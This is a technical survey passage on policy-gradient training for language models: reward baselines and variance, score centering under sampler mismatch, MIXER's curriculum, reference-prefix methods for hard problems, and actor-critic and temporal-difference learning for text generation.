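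*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in programs that carry out long tasks. A later mistake can cause failure even after a good early step, so the same step is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. The paper states that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The variance of the rewards it uses cannot grow this way, because they are either 0 or 1 and their variance is therefore at most 0.25. With such rewards, the growth has to come from the sum of log-probability gradients.

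Rare tokens are another source of noise. Suppose a model chooses between a common token with probability 0.99 and a rare one with probability 0.01, again with one parameter. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.99 when it samples the rare token and −0.01 when it samples the common one. If the rare token earns a reward of 1, the common one earns 0, and there is no baseline, the gradient estimate from a single sample is 0.99 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.0099 and its standard deviation is 0.0985. A batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no rare token, in which case the batch's estimate is zero.

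With a softmax, the gradient of $\log p_a$ with respect to the logits is $\mathbf{1}_a - p$, which is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$, however rare the action $a$. Jiang and colleagues describe the gradients from rare actions as potentially unbounded. The derivative with respect to $p_a$ itself is $1/p_a$, which does grow without limit as $p_a$ shrinks, but the softmax cancels this factor. Rare tokens are difficult because a few samples carry nearly all of the information.

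Prompts also differ from one another. Choi and colleagues split the noise of a batch of $B$ outputs, with $m$ outputs for each prompt, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the estimates vary among outputs for one prompt, and $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt. A baseline can reduce only the first part, because it does not change any prompt's true gradient. For a fixed total number of outputs, more outputs per prompt mean fewer prompts and a larger second part. Choi and colleagues confirmed this on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the quality of the baseline held the same, eight outputs per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one, and the gap was larger when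 the prompts came from several subjects rather than mathematics alone. In practice, the extra outputs often supply the baseline, so there is a trade-off between a better baseline and more prompts.

### The baseline with the least noise

*Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) treats the baseline as a control variate, a standard tool for estimating averages from random samples. The method subtracts a quantity whose average is known, in this case zero, chosen so that its fluctuations cancel some of those in the estimate.

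Let $s$ be the gradient of the output's log-probability. Adding up the variances of all the components of the estimate gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2 \lVert s \rVert^2\big] - \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

Only the first term depends on $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best constant baseline for a prompt:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert s \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s \rVert^2\big]}$$

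*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) explains that this baseline is an average reward in which outputs with larger gradients count for more. It equals the ordinary mean only if reward and squared gradient size are uncorrelated.

Jiang and colleagues show that any baseline $b$ other than $b^*$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\lVert s \rVert^2]\,(b - b^*)^2$ to the variance. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 11, $b^*$ is 10.5 and $\mathbb{E}[\lVert s \rVert^2]$ is 0.25. Using no baseline adds 0.25 × 10.5² = 27.56, which is the square of the standard deviation of 5.25. Jiang and colleagues also write the variance as $\mathbb{E}[\lVert s \rVert^2]$ times the variance of $R - b$, but this does not hold in general. With $b = 10.5$ it gives 0.0625, although the true variance is zero.

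With two actions, the best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) credits this result to Dayan in 1990. For the rare token above, the mean reward is 0.01, while the best baseline is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. With the mean as baseline, the two possible gradient estimates are 0.9801 and 0.0001, so almost all of the variance remains. With 0.99 as baseline, both estimates are 0.0099, so the variance is zero.

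However, calculating the baseline of 0.99 requires knowing the rare token's reward, which the samples are supposed to reveal. Williams observed that this baseline is harder to estimate than the mean, and judged that it had sped up learning only slightly in Dayan's simulations.

Weaver and Tao proved that, in tasks that continue indefinitely, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. The discount factor is a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later reward. In a system with three states, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4 and very close to the average with 0.99. This result supports using the mean reward as a baseline in tasks where each action shares the credit for a long stream of rewards, most of which hardly depend on it. It does not carry over directly to an answer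 that ends with a single reward. Greensmith and colleagues showed that the average reward can be a suboptimal baseline.

Han and Hu expect the best baseline for language models to lie above the mean reward, because squared gradient size grows with output length and longer answers tend to earn higher rewards. They conclude that the mean may be far from optimal.

How much this matters depends on how strongly length and reward are related. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt have 100 tokens and are correct 40% of the time, and half have 300 tokens and are correct 60% of the time. If squared gradient size is proportional to length, the best baseline is (100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.55, while the mean reward is 0.5. Compared with the best baseline, using the mean reward makes the mean squared size of the gradient estimate only 1% larger, while using no baseline makes it more than twice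 as large. The mean reward is therefore a good baseline here, although it was nearly useless in the rare-token example.

### Score centering

The proof that a baseline adds no bias assumes that the outputs come from the model being trained. In current systems this is only approximately true, because one program generates the outputs and another computes the gradients, with slightly different rounding. To save time, the generating program may also store its numbers with fewer bits or use parameters that are several updates old.

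Let $q$ be the next-token probabilities of the sampler, the program that generates outputs, and $p$ those of the model in training. The average of $\mathbf{1}_a - p$ over tokens drawn from $q$ is $q - p$, which is zero only if the two agree. Marek and Ryabinin split the expected update at a given prefix into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

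Here $s$ is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability and $\bar{s}$ is its average under the sampler. Only the covariance depends on which token led to which reward. The drift is present even if every output earns the same reward and there is nothing to learn. For example, if the model being trained has token probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the sampler has $q = (0.52, 0.29, 0.19)$, and the reward is always 1, the average gradient with respect to the logits is (0.02, −0.01, −0.01).

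When the expected reward is positive, drift pulls the model towards the sampler. The sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the model and receives the model's new parameters after each update. Each new copy therefore distorts a model that has already moved towards the previous distorted copy, and the error builds up. If the sampler were fixed, the drift would do little harm, because the model would come to match it.

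Score centering subtracts $\bar{s}$ from each token's gradient, which removes the drift exactly. At the logits, $(\mathbf{1}_a - p) - (q - p) = \mathbf{1}_a - q$, so the correction replaces the model's probabilities with the sampler's. Marek and Ryabinin describe it as correcting bias, whereas a baseline normally reduces variance. It changes nothing when the sampler and model assign the same probabilities. A baseline equal to the exact expected reward at each prefix would also cancel the drift on average, but it would require a critic.

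The older remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each gradient by the ratio $p/q$ for the sampled token or for the whole output. The whole-output ratio corrects the mismatch completely but can add a lot of noise, because it is the product of the token ratios. If each token's ratio is 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Most systems therefore use single-token ratios and cap them, which leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

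Marek and Ryabinin tested the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model with 30 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. They made the sampler progressively less precise:

| Precision of the sampler | Training accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 58% without any correction |
| 4-bit cache of intermediate results | Score centering 52%, capped ratios 51%; the uncorrected version collapsed within 200 steps |
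| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | Score centering 30%, capped ratios 12%, all other methods below 5% |

Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch in the last two rows severe, as a stand-in for long training with a milder mismatch, where they expect drift to build up more slowly. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. In a separate test on a smaller model, where they updated the sampler's parameters only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with capped or filtered ratios.

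Han and Hu worked out when centering is necessary if the baseline is the mean reward of several outputs for the same prompt. With one ratio for the whole output, centering is unnecessary because the average gradient is the same for all outputs to a prompt, so subtracting the mean reward already cancels it. But with a separate capped ratio for each token, the average differs between prefixes, and leaving out centering generally introduces a bias.

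Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularized Score Centering* that even after centering, the reward following a token depends on how the sampler finished the output. If the model has since changed a great deal, it would finish differently, and the same token might be worth more or less. They add a penalty that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the sampler's. With this penalty and capped ratios, the score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, was 14.3% higher than with score centering alone.

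### The policy gradient theorem

REINFORCE uses the reward that an output happened to receive. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, express the same gradient through expected rewards. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on, and let $d^\pi(s)$ measure how often the policy visits state $s$. The policy gradient theorem states that

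$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Changing the parameters also changes which states the policy visits, yet the formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$. The proof shows why, and it is short for text. Write $h$ for a prefix, $hv$ for the same prefix with token $v$ added, and $V(h)$ for the expected reward from $h$. Then $V(h) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\,V(hv)$, and the product rule gives

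$$\nabla V(h) = \sum_v \nabla \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\, V(hv) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\, \nabla V(hv)$$

The first sum is the theorem's term for prefix $h$, since $V(hv)$ is the value $Q$ of choosing $v$ after $h$. The second sum is the average of the same gradient one token later. Expanding it repeatedly produces one term for every prefix, weighted by the probability of reaching that prefix. The expansion stops at the end of the output, where the reward is a fixed number with a gradient of zero.

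In practice $Q^\pi$ is unknown. REINFORCE uses the actual reward instead, which gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average but varies with the random sampling of all later tokens. The alternative is to train a second model, a critic, to estimate expected rewards. Sutton and colleagues also showed that subtracting any function of the state from $Q^\pi$ leaves the gradient unchanged, and they recommended subtracting the best available estimate of $V$. The difference $Q - V$, called the advantage, is how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state.

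A baseline of this kind can change as the output is generated. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to answer questions by searching repeatedly, and compared the expected reward partway through with the average reward for the whole question. The difference between the two could grow as they allowed more searches, because a successful search makes a correct answer much more likely and a failed one makes it less likely.

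Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods with a value function, and that learning such a function to reduce the variance "appears to be essential for rapid learning". Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so this was a judgment about the methods of the time. Researchers have since tested that judgment by training language models with and without critics.

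## MIXER: starting from a supervised model and handing over to REINFORCE

REINFORCE learns from differences between rewards. If every output a model samples scores zero, the reward carries no information about which tokens to make more probable. A language model with random parameters has this problem, and Ranzato and colleagues designed MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) to avoid it.

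### Why a random start fails

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an untrained model gives each word a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. If the reference is a headline of ten different words and the model samples ten words, about 99% of samples contain none of the reference words. Matching runs of two or more words, which BLEU and ROUGE-2 count, are far rarer.

Ranzato and colleagues use perplexity to describe the difference that supervised training makes. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model chooses among at each step. It is near 10,000 for an untrained model, and it was 50 for a good model trained on one of their data sets. Over ten words, this cuts the effective number of outputs from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$. That is still far too many to search, but the samples now resemble real headlines, so some of them score better than others.

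Plain REINFORCE from random parameters never converged in a reasonable time on any of their three tasks, so they reported no scores for it.

### Moving the boundary

MIXER starts with cross-entropy and gives REINFORCE a growing share of each output, beginning at the end:

1. Train the model with cross-entropy alone for 20 or 25 epochs (passes through the training data).
2. For an output of $T$ tokens, keep cross-entropy on the first $T - \Delta$ tokens, where $\Delta$ is 2 or 3. Let the model continue from this reference prefix by sampling the last $\Delta$ tokens, score the result, and apply REINFORCE to the sampled tokens. Do this for five epochs.
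3. Move the boundary back by another $\Delta$ tokens, train for five more epochs, and repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole output.

Let $s$ be the number of tokens still under cross-entropy and $p_t$ the model's next-token probabilities at step $t$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \begin{cases} p_t - \mathbf{1}_{y^*_t} & \text{for } t \le s \\ (R - b_t)\,(p_t - \mathbf{1}_{y_t}) & \text{for } t > s \end{cases}$$

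The first line is the cross-entropy gradient for the reference token, and the second is the REINFORCE gradient for the sampled token, with a baseline $b_t$. MIXER doesn't use reference tokens as targets after the boundary, so it avoids the misaligned targets of scheduled sampling.

For an output of 15 tokens, with the settings that worked best for summaries and captions ($\Delta = 2$), the schedule is:

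| Epochs | Tokens under cross-entropy | Tokens under REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1–15 | none |
| 21–25 | 1–13 | 14–15 |
| 26–30 | 1–11 | 12–15 |
| 31–35 | 1–9 | 10–15 |
| 36–40 | 1–7 | 8–15 |
| 41–45 | 1–5 | 6–15 |
| 46–50 | 1–3 | 4–15 |
| 51–55 | 1 | 2–15 |

The published pseudocode ends at the last row, where one token still uses the cross-entropy loss, but the paper's text describes eventually using REINFORCE for the whole output.

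In epochs 21 to 25 the model samples only the last two tokens. At a perplexity of 50 it chooses among about 2,500 endings, compared with about $3 \times 10^{25}$ complete outputs. When it later samples the last four tokens, it has already been trained to generate the final two.

A linear regression computes the baseline $b_t$ from the network's hidden state, the list of numbers in which a recurrent network summarizes the prefix. The regression learns to predict the final reward $R$ by minimizing the squared error $(b_t - R)^2$. Ranzato and colleagues did not propagate this error into the network, to prevent feedback loops. The baseline adds no bias because the hidden state depends only on earlier tokens. Poor predictions can still slow learning, and Ranzato and colleagues name better reward estimates as a goal for future work.

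### Results on three tasks

Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER with small recurrent networks on three tasks:

- **Summarization:** writing a news article's headline from its first sentence, with 179,414 training pairs and ROUGE-2 as the reward.
- **Translation:** German to English, with about 160,000 sentences of subtitles from TED talks and BLEU as the reward.
- **Image captioning:** about 80,000 training images with five human captions each, again with BLEU.

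They compared it with cross-entropy training, with DAD (the scheme behind scheduled sampling) and with an end-to-end variant of their own. The end-to-end variant feeds the network a blend of the $k$ most probable words from the previous step, weighted by their probabilities, where ordinary generation feeds back a single word. The blend changes smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary differentiation works through the whole sequence, but the loss is still cross-entropy at each position. With greedy decoding, the test scores were:

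| Task | Cross-entropy | DAD | End-to-end | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on every task, but its lead over DAD varied widely. In translation, DAD achieved four fifths of MIXER's improvement over cross-entropy without any sequence-level reward, which suggests that much of the gain came from training on the model's own words. In summarization, DAD scored below cross-entropy, while MIXER scored 3.2 points above it. The end-to-end variant also trains on the model's own predictions, yet it never beat cross-entropy by more than 0.03 points.

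Beam search improved every method, including MIXER, but on two of the three tasks no other method matched greedy MIXER, even with the slower beam search. For translation, Bahdanau and colleagues estimated from a chart that the beam search scores were at most 20.3 for cross-entropy and 21.9 for MIXER. Beam search therefore reduced MIXER's lead from 3.0 points to about 1.6.

### Which ingredient mattered

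MIXER combines a supervised start, a gradual handover and a learned baseline. Ranzato and colleagues wrote that the gradual schedule was important on all three tasks. The only ablation they describe used a mixed loss without the schedule, and it failed to get training started from random parameters. This shows that a random start is hard to overcome, but it doesn't test switching a supervised model to REINFORCE all at once.

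Bahdanau and colleagues started from a supervised model and applied REINFORCE to the whole output from the beginning, using the same translation data and the same kind of linear baseline. They got 20.92 BLEU with greedy decoding, slightly above MIXER's 20.73.

However, their supervised model was also stronger, scoring 19.33 against 17.74, so they advised caution about the comparison. REINFORCE improved their model by 1.6 points, about half of what MIXER had added to its weaker one. With beam search, REINFORCE no longer helped, scoring 21.35 against the supervised model's 21.46. The smaller gain could be due to the missing curriculum or to the stronger starting model, which left less room for improvement.

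Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) give clearer evidence in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. They at first used MIXER's curriculum, adding one sampled word per epoch, but then found that training on whole captions immediately after the supervised stage was faster and gave equal or better scores. This held for both REINFORCE with a learned baseline and their own method, SCST. Captions are only about ten words long, so the result may not carry over to much longer outputs.

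The experiments of Rennie and colleagues also separate the effect of the baseline (CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100):

| Training | Simpler model, with curriculum | Attention model, without curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 90.9 | 97.9 |
| Then REINFORCE without a baseline | 101.9 | 110.4 |
| Then REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 104.9 | 113.2 |

In both columns, starting from a supervised model and then training with REINFORCE without a baseline gives about four fifths of the improvement, and adding the learned baseline gives the rest.

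Supervised training can also go on too long before reinforcement learning begins. Rennie and colleagues stopped the supervised training of their attention model early so that it would sample more varied captions at the start of reinforcement learning. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one caption samples few alternatives to compare.

Later methods therefore kept the supervised start but mostly dropped the gradual handover. Once a model's samples earn a range of rewards, REINFORCE can train the model on whole outputs, and a slow transition only delays that training.

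### The return of reference prefixes

That condition fails again when the reward depends on correctness and the problems are hard. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Current algorithms such as GRPO use the average reward of several samples as the baseline. If all the samples for a problem fail, every reward equals the baseline and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient.

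Since 2025, several groups have responded by giving the model the first part of a correct solution and applying reinforcement learning to the rest. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, explain the benefit with a simple calculation. If a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each right with probability $p$, it solves the problem with probability $p^n$. For 20 steps and $p = 0.8$, that is about 1%. If the prompt already contains the first 19 steps, the chance is 80%. Training can then remove one step at a time from the prompt, so the model faces 20 easy searches in turn instead of one that almost always fails.

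Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, prove a version of this for a tree of possible outputs with $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps. For any algorithm without such prefixes, there is a problem on which it must try at least $B^H/4$ complete outputs to reach a 50% success rate. With prefixes, their algorithm needs a number on the order of

$$\frac{B\,H^5\,(\log B)^2}{\Delta_R^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the gap between the reward for a correct output and the next best reward. For $B = 10$, $H = 20$ and $\Delta_R = 0.9$, the first number is $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ and the second is about $2 \times 10^8$, apart from a constant factor. The lower bound describes the worst case, in which nothing distinguishes the right path until the end. A pretrained model usually has some idea of which steps are promising.

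#### Whether to train on the prefix

UFT is the closest of these methods to MIXER, because it also raises the probability of the reference prefix while it applies reinforcement learning to the continuation. The prefix shrinks to nothing over the first 300 of 500 training steps. Its length varies at random around a smoothly falling average, because Liu and colleagues found that shortening it in fixed stages, as MIXER does, made training less stable. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks depended strongly on the size of the model:

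| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.25% | 32.15% |
| Supervised training on solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.28% | 17.34% |
| UFT | 9.45% | 30.93% |

All of these models had already learned to predict text, so even the "reinforcement learning only" runs did not start from random weights. The small model needed the reference solutions, while the larger one did best without them. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger model's poor result after supervised training to overfitting. When they gave small models prefixes without training on them, the models did worse than with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

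Qu and colleagues use prefixes only as starting points and do not train the model on them. In their experiments, long supervised training on human solutions made the model memorize the solutions and then explore too little. Shorter training left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also uses prefixes only as starting points, and takes them from the model's own earlier successes. It reached the same training reward twice as fast as supervised training on those successes followed by reinforcement learning, even counting the computation used to collect the successes.

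#### Whether to shorten it gradually

For each hard problem, POPE picks the shortest of several prefixes from which the model succeeds at least once, and keeps it throughout training, with no handover. Half of the training prompts include the prefix. Skills learned with the prefix carried over to the problems without it, apparently because the model often goes back over the given steps. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to those steps, it solved more problems with a prefix but fewer without one.

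A curriculum matters more when a solution is a long chain of dependent steps. Amani and colleagues, including Samy Bengio, a co-author of the scheduled sampling paper, adjust the prefix separately for each problem. They lengthen the next prefix if the average reward falls below a threshold and shorten it otherwise. They tested this on an artificial task with 16 linked steps, where a random output has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being valid. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. The adaptive curriculum learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3, a 2024 method that mixes prefixes of all lengths throughout training, had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

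On GSM8k, a set of school math problems with few steps, R3 did slightly better than the adaptive curriculum, scoring 41.5% against 39.2% with a 1-billion-parameter model. The curriculum also did not help when the model could already learn to solve nearly every training problem without help.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, compares several schedules directly. His method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, adjusts the prefixes during training to keep the success rate near 50%. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the samples for a problem then differ most. In the last fifth of training, the prefixes shrink to zero. With equal training computation, a model with 1.7 billion parameters achieved the following accuracy on hard mathematics problems that were not in its training data, always without a prefix:

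| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without prefixes | 30.1% |
| Supervised training on solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Prefixes of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Prefixes that shrink steadily from 80% of the solution to zero | 36.8% |
| Prefixes adjusted to the success rate, not forced to zero | 44.8% |
| Prefixes adjusted to the success rate, then reduced to zero | 48.2% |

The schedule in the fourth row is the closest to MIXER's, and it did hardly better than leaving the prefixes unchanged. Adjusting them to the model's progress helped much more. The benefit of the final reduction to zero is less certain, because several rows come from a single training run, with a margin of error of about three points either way.

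Like MIXER, these methods have the model learn the end of an output first, but they do so for problems that it would otherwise almost never solve. The most successful ones use a measured success rate instead of a fixed schedule. The need for these methods seems to shrink as models improve. Beliaev found that the gain over plain GRPO was 22 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9 points for one with 4 billion.

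## Actor-critic training for text

MIXER uses its prediction of the final reward only as a baseline, so the model still learns from the reward each sampled output received. In actor-critic methods, the policy is called the actor, and a critic's predictions replace some or all of that reward.

### Learning to act and learning to predict

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a system that learned to push a cart so that a pole hinged to it stayed balanced. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later explained the system in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, possibly long after the push that caused the failure. One component chose the pushes, and a second learned from the failure signal to evaluate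 the situation at every moment, so the first could learn without waiting for a failure.

*Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2000) compares this design with two simpler ones. Actor-only methods such as REINFORCE estimate each gradient from new episodes alone. Critic-only methods learn values and derive a policy from them, but a good approximation of the values does not guarantee a good policy. An actor-critic method stores what it has learned from past episodes in the critic and still improves the policy by gradient steps.

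The critic has to evaluate a policy that keeps changing. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore had the critic learn on a faster time scale than the actor, with the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's shrinking towards zero during training. The policy then hardly changes between critic updates, so the critic's estimates can keep up with it.

### Temporal-difference learning

The simplest way to train a critic is to wait for the reward $R$ and move the estimate for every prefix towards it. This is Monte Carlo learning. With $V(h_t)$ for the critic's estimate after $t$ tokens and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the update is

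$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\,[R - V(h_t)]$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analyzed as a method in its own right, moves each estimate towards the next one:

$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\,[r_{t+1} + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is any reward that arrives with the next token, and the value after the last token is zero. Using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping.

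Suppose an output has three tokens and earns a reward of 1 at the end. The critic's estimates are 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 after it and 0.3 after the second token. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two methods change them as follows:

| | Before the first token | After one token | After two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After a Monte Carlo update | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
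| After a TD update | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

Monte Carlo learning raises all three estimates because the reward was higher than any of them. TD learning lowers the middle one because the second token led to a prefix whose estimated value is only 0.3.

The TD errors are the quantities in square brackets in the TD update, here 0.3, −0.5 and 0.7. They can also train the actor, making the first and third tokens more probable and the second less probable. REINFORCE with the same estimates as baselines would weight the tokens by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, making all three more probable.

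TD learning can be slow to pass a reward back to earlier prefixes. If all three estimates start at 0.5, the first update changes only the last one, and the output must appear twice more before the first estimate changes. Sutton used a parameter $\lambda$ to define a range of intermediate methods. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the TD update above, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the same total change as Monte Carlo learning.

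He compared them on a random walk over five positions, where the task was to predict which end the walk would reach. When he trained each method repeatedly on ten recorded walks until the estimates settled, $\lambda = 0$ gave the smallest error and $\lambda = 1$ the largest. After a single pass, a value near 0.3 was best.

### Less variance in exchange for bias

An estimate can be a better learning target than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a new position leads to this bad position, but the player wins anyway. Monte Carlo learning rates the new position as good, while TD learning rates it as bad. The TD rating is more likely to be right because the known value averages over the luck that decided this one game.

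The example does not carry over directly to text. Two different board positions can lead to the same third position, but two different prefixes never lead to the same longer prefix, because each contains everything written so far. The benefit for text therefore depends on the critic generalizing from one prefix to similar ones. Sutton also notes that TD learning fails if the bad position always leads to a win when it is reached from the new one. A critic for text makes the corresponding mistake when it gives two prefixes similar values even though an early word in one of them has changed its expected reward.

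A critic's value estimate can be more accurate than the average of a few sampled rewards but less accurate than the average of many. Suppose outputs from some prefix earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the critic wrongly estimates the value at 0.3. The critic's squared error is 0.04, compared with a mean squared error of 0.09 for a single sampled reward and 0.045 for the average of two. Averaging more samples reduces the error to 0.03 with three and 0.0009 with 100, while the critic's error stays at 0.04 until the critic improves.

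The theory offers limited protection against this bias. Sutton and colleagues proved that a critic can replace the true values without changing the gradient, but only if it has finished learning and has a form tied to the policy, which in practice means it is linear in the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities. The critic's remaining errors then cancel out of the gradient. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that with such linear critics and $\lambda = 1$, the actor's gradient converges to zero under certain conditions, which usually means a local optimum. For $\lambda$ below but close to 1, they proved only that the gradient repeatedly becomes small. They still expected these versions to work better in practice because they are much less noisy. Neither guarantee covers the neural network critics that researchers use for text.

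### A value for every candidate word

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a recurrent network as the critic for a translation model. For each prefix $h$ of a sampled translation, it estimates $\hat Q(a; h)$, the reward still to come if the actor writes $a$ next and then continues by sampling. It does so for every word $a$ in the vocabulary, which had 22,822 English words in the German–English experiments. The actor's gradient estimate is

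$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid h_{t-1})\, \hat Q(a; h_{t-1})$$

This is the policy gradient theorem with the critic's estimates in place of the true values, whereas REINFORCE uses only the sampled word and its reward.

With $p$ for the actor's next-word probabilities, the derivative of the inner sum with respect to the logit of word $v$ is

$$p_v \Big(\hat Q_v - \sum_a p_a \hat Q_a\Big)$$

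The sum subtracts the average value automatically, so the method needs no separate baseline. Take three words with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and values (0.4, 0.6, 0.1). The average value is 0.4, and the gradient is (0, 0.06, −0.06). REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.4 and rewards equal to these values gives (0, 0, 0) if it samples the first word, (−0.10, 0.14, −0.04) if it samples the second, and (0.15, 0.09, −0.24) if it samples the third. The probability-weighted average of these gradients is also (0, 0.06, −0.06). Summing over all words gives this average directly, which removes the noise from the choice of word but not from the choice of prefix. In *Mean Actor-Critic*, Allen, Asadi and colleagues (2017) proved that using all the action values in this way reduces the variance of the gradient estimate.

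The critic's own target contains a similar sum:

$$q_t = r_t + \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h_t)\, \hat Q'(a; h_t)$$

The primes mark slowly changing copies of the actor and critic. Ordinary TD methods use only the next action the agent took, but Bahdanau and colleagues could sum over all possible next actions because text generation involves no random environment.

The critic also reads the reference translation, which the actor cannot see. It encodes the reference as the actor encodes the German sentence, then follows the actor's output word by word. BLEU is a fixed function of the output and the reference, so a critic without the reference would have to guess which of several good translations would score highest. The system needs the critic only during training, so the trained actor can still translate sentences that have no reference. Researchers returned to critics with this kind of privileged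 information in 2026.

In one example, the reference is "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor wrote "one of them i want to tell you about here". For the first word, the critic gave its highest values to "and" and "there". Where the actor wrote "tell", the critic gave "talk" a value of 3.7 and the next best word, "you", 2.4. The critic can thus give a high value to a suitable word even after a prefix that does not match the reference, whereas scheduled sampling uses fixed targets regardless of the prefix.

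### Keeping the two models stable

The actor learns from the critic's estimates, and the critic learns from the actor's samples and from its own estimates, so errors can feed on themselves. Bahdanau and colleagues added several safeguards and tested what happened without some of them. The scores are the best that greedy decoding reached on validation data in the first ten epochs, and some were still rising:

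| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full method | 23.16 |
| No delay in the target network | 8.14 |
| No temporal-difference learning | 16.36 |
| No penalty on the spread of critic values | 20.55 |
| No rewards for partial translations | 22.61 |
| No delay in the actor that generates samples | 22.88 |

**Target network.** If the critic computes its own targets, every update also moves the targets, and with a neural network the estimates can diverge. A second copy of the critic, with parameters $\phi'$, therefore supplies the value estimates in the targets. After each update it moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic's parameters $\phi$:

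$$\phi' \leftarrow (1 - \tau)\,\phi' + \tau\,\phi$$

With $\tau = 0.001$, the copy takes about 700 updates to close half of a gap between it and the critic. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 worked nearly as well, but training failed with $\tau = 1$, which makes the copy identical to the critic. Bahdanau and colleagues also tried removing the copy and adjusting the critic's predictions and targets together. This made the predictions agree better with the targets but made them an unreliable guide for the actor.

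The samples come from a delayed actor, which is a slowly updated copy of the actor. The policy that the critic evaluates therefore changes little from one update to the next, much as in the two-time-scale scheme of Konda and Tsitsiklis. Removing the delay lowered performance by only 0.3 points.

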